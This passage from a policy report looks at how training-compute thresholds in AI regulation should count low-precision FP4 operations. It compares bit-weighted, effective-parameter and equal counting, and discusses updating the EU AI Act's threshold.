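A compute limit that weights operations by bit width is easy to game. If the limit were 10^26 operations at 16 bits, a developer could switch to FP4 and perform up to 4 × 10^26 without crossing it. The recipe from NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, with 16% of the linear layers in BF16, averages 5.9 bits and would allow 2.7 times as many operations. The extra training would far outweigh the small loss in quality, so the rule would encourage developers to build more capable models in a lower-precision format. Regulators would also have to verify the format of every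 layer, which is harder than checking a parameter count.

### Converting to an effective count

A precision scaling law offers a third approach. The formula from Kumar and colleagues, given earlier, turns a model trained with coarse numbers into the smaller high-precision model that would perform equally well. Putting that effective number of parameters into the usual formula gives

effective operations ≈ 6 × effective parameters × training tokens

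In principle, this method best fits the purpose of a threshold. Legislators care about operation counts only because the counts help predict capabilities, so an operation that improves the model less should count for less. At the exchange rate above, Ultra's 6.6 × 10^24 operations would count as about 5.8 × 10^24. A developer could perform about 13% more operations in FP4 than in BF16 before reaching the same limit, compared with up to 300% more under bit weighting.

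No regulator counts compute this way, and Kumar and colleagues wrote their formula to help developers choose a precision. A regulator that adopted the method would have to pick one scaling law, and the published laws disagree because low-precision training techniques keep improving. A developer could submit an estimate from a law based on crude rounding, claim a large reduction in its counted compute, and train with a better method. Disproving the claim would take a comparison run in BF16, which at full scale costs more than the original run.

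Precision is also far from the largest influence on how much capability an operation adds. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that training a model to reason probably adds more capability per operation than further pretraining does. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had additional reasoning training and more time to think. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48% to 77% with a small amount of extra compute. Correcting a compute count for precision but not for the type of training would complicate it without making it much more accurate.

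### Cheaper operations and fixed limits

Equal counting is the best of the three rules for a legal threshold, but under it, more developers can afford to cross a fixed limit as each operation gets cheaper. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 18 GB300 racks in BF16 and three in FP4, though the FP4 figure rises to about nine at the measured speedup for NVFP4.

Erben and colleagues want thresholds to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP, for dates from August 2025 to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. They recommend raising the threshold regularly to keep up with the largest training runs, whose compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise want regulators to update the thresholds, and to use them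 only to decide which models deserve a closer look.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already tells the Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary in light of developments such as "increased hardware efficiency", a phrase that fairly describes faster 4-bit circuits. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.
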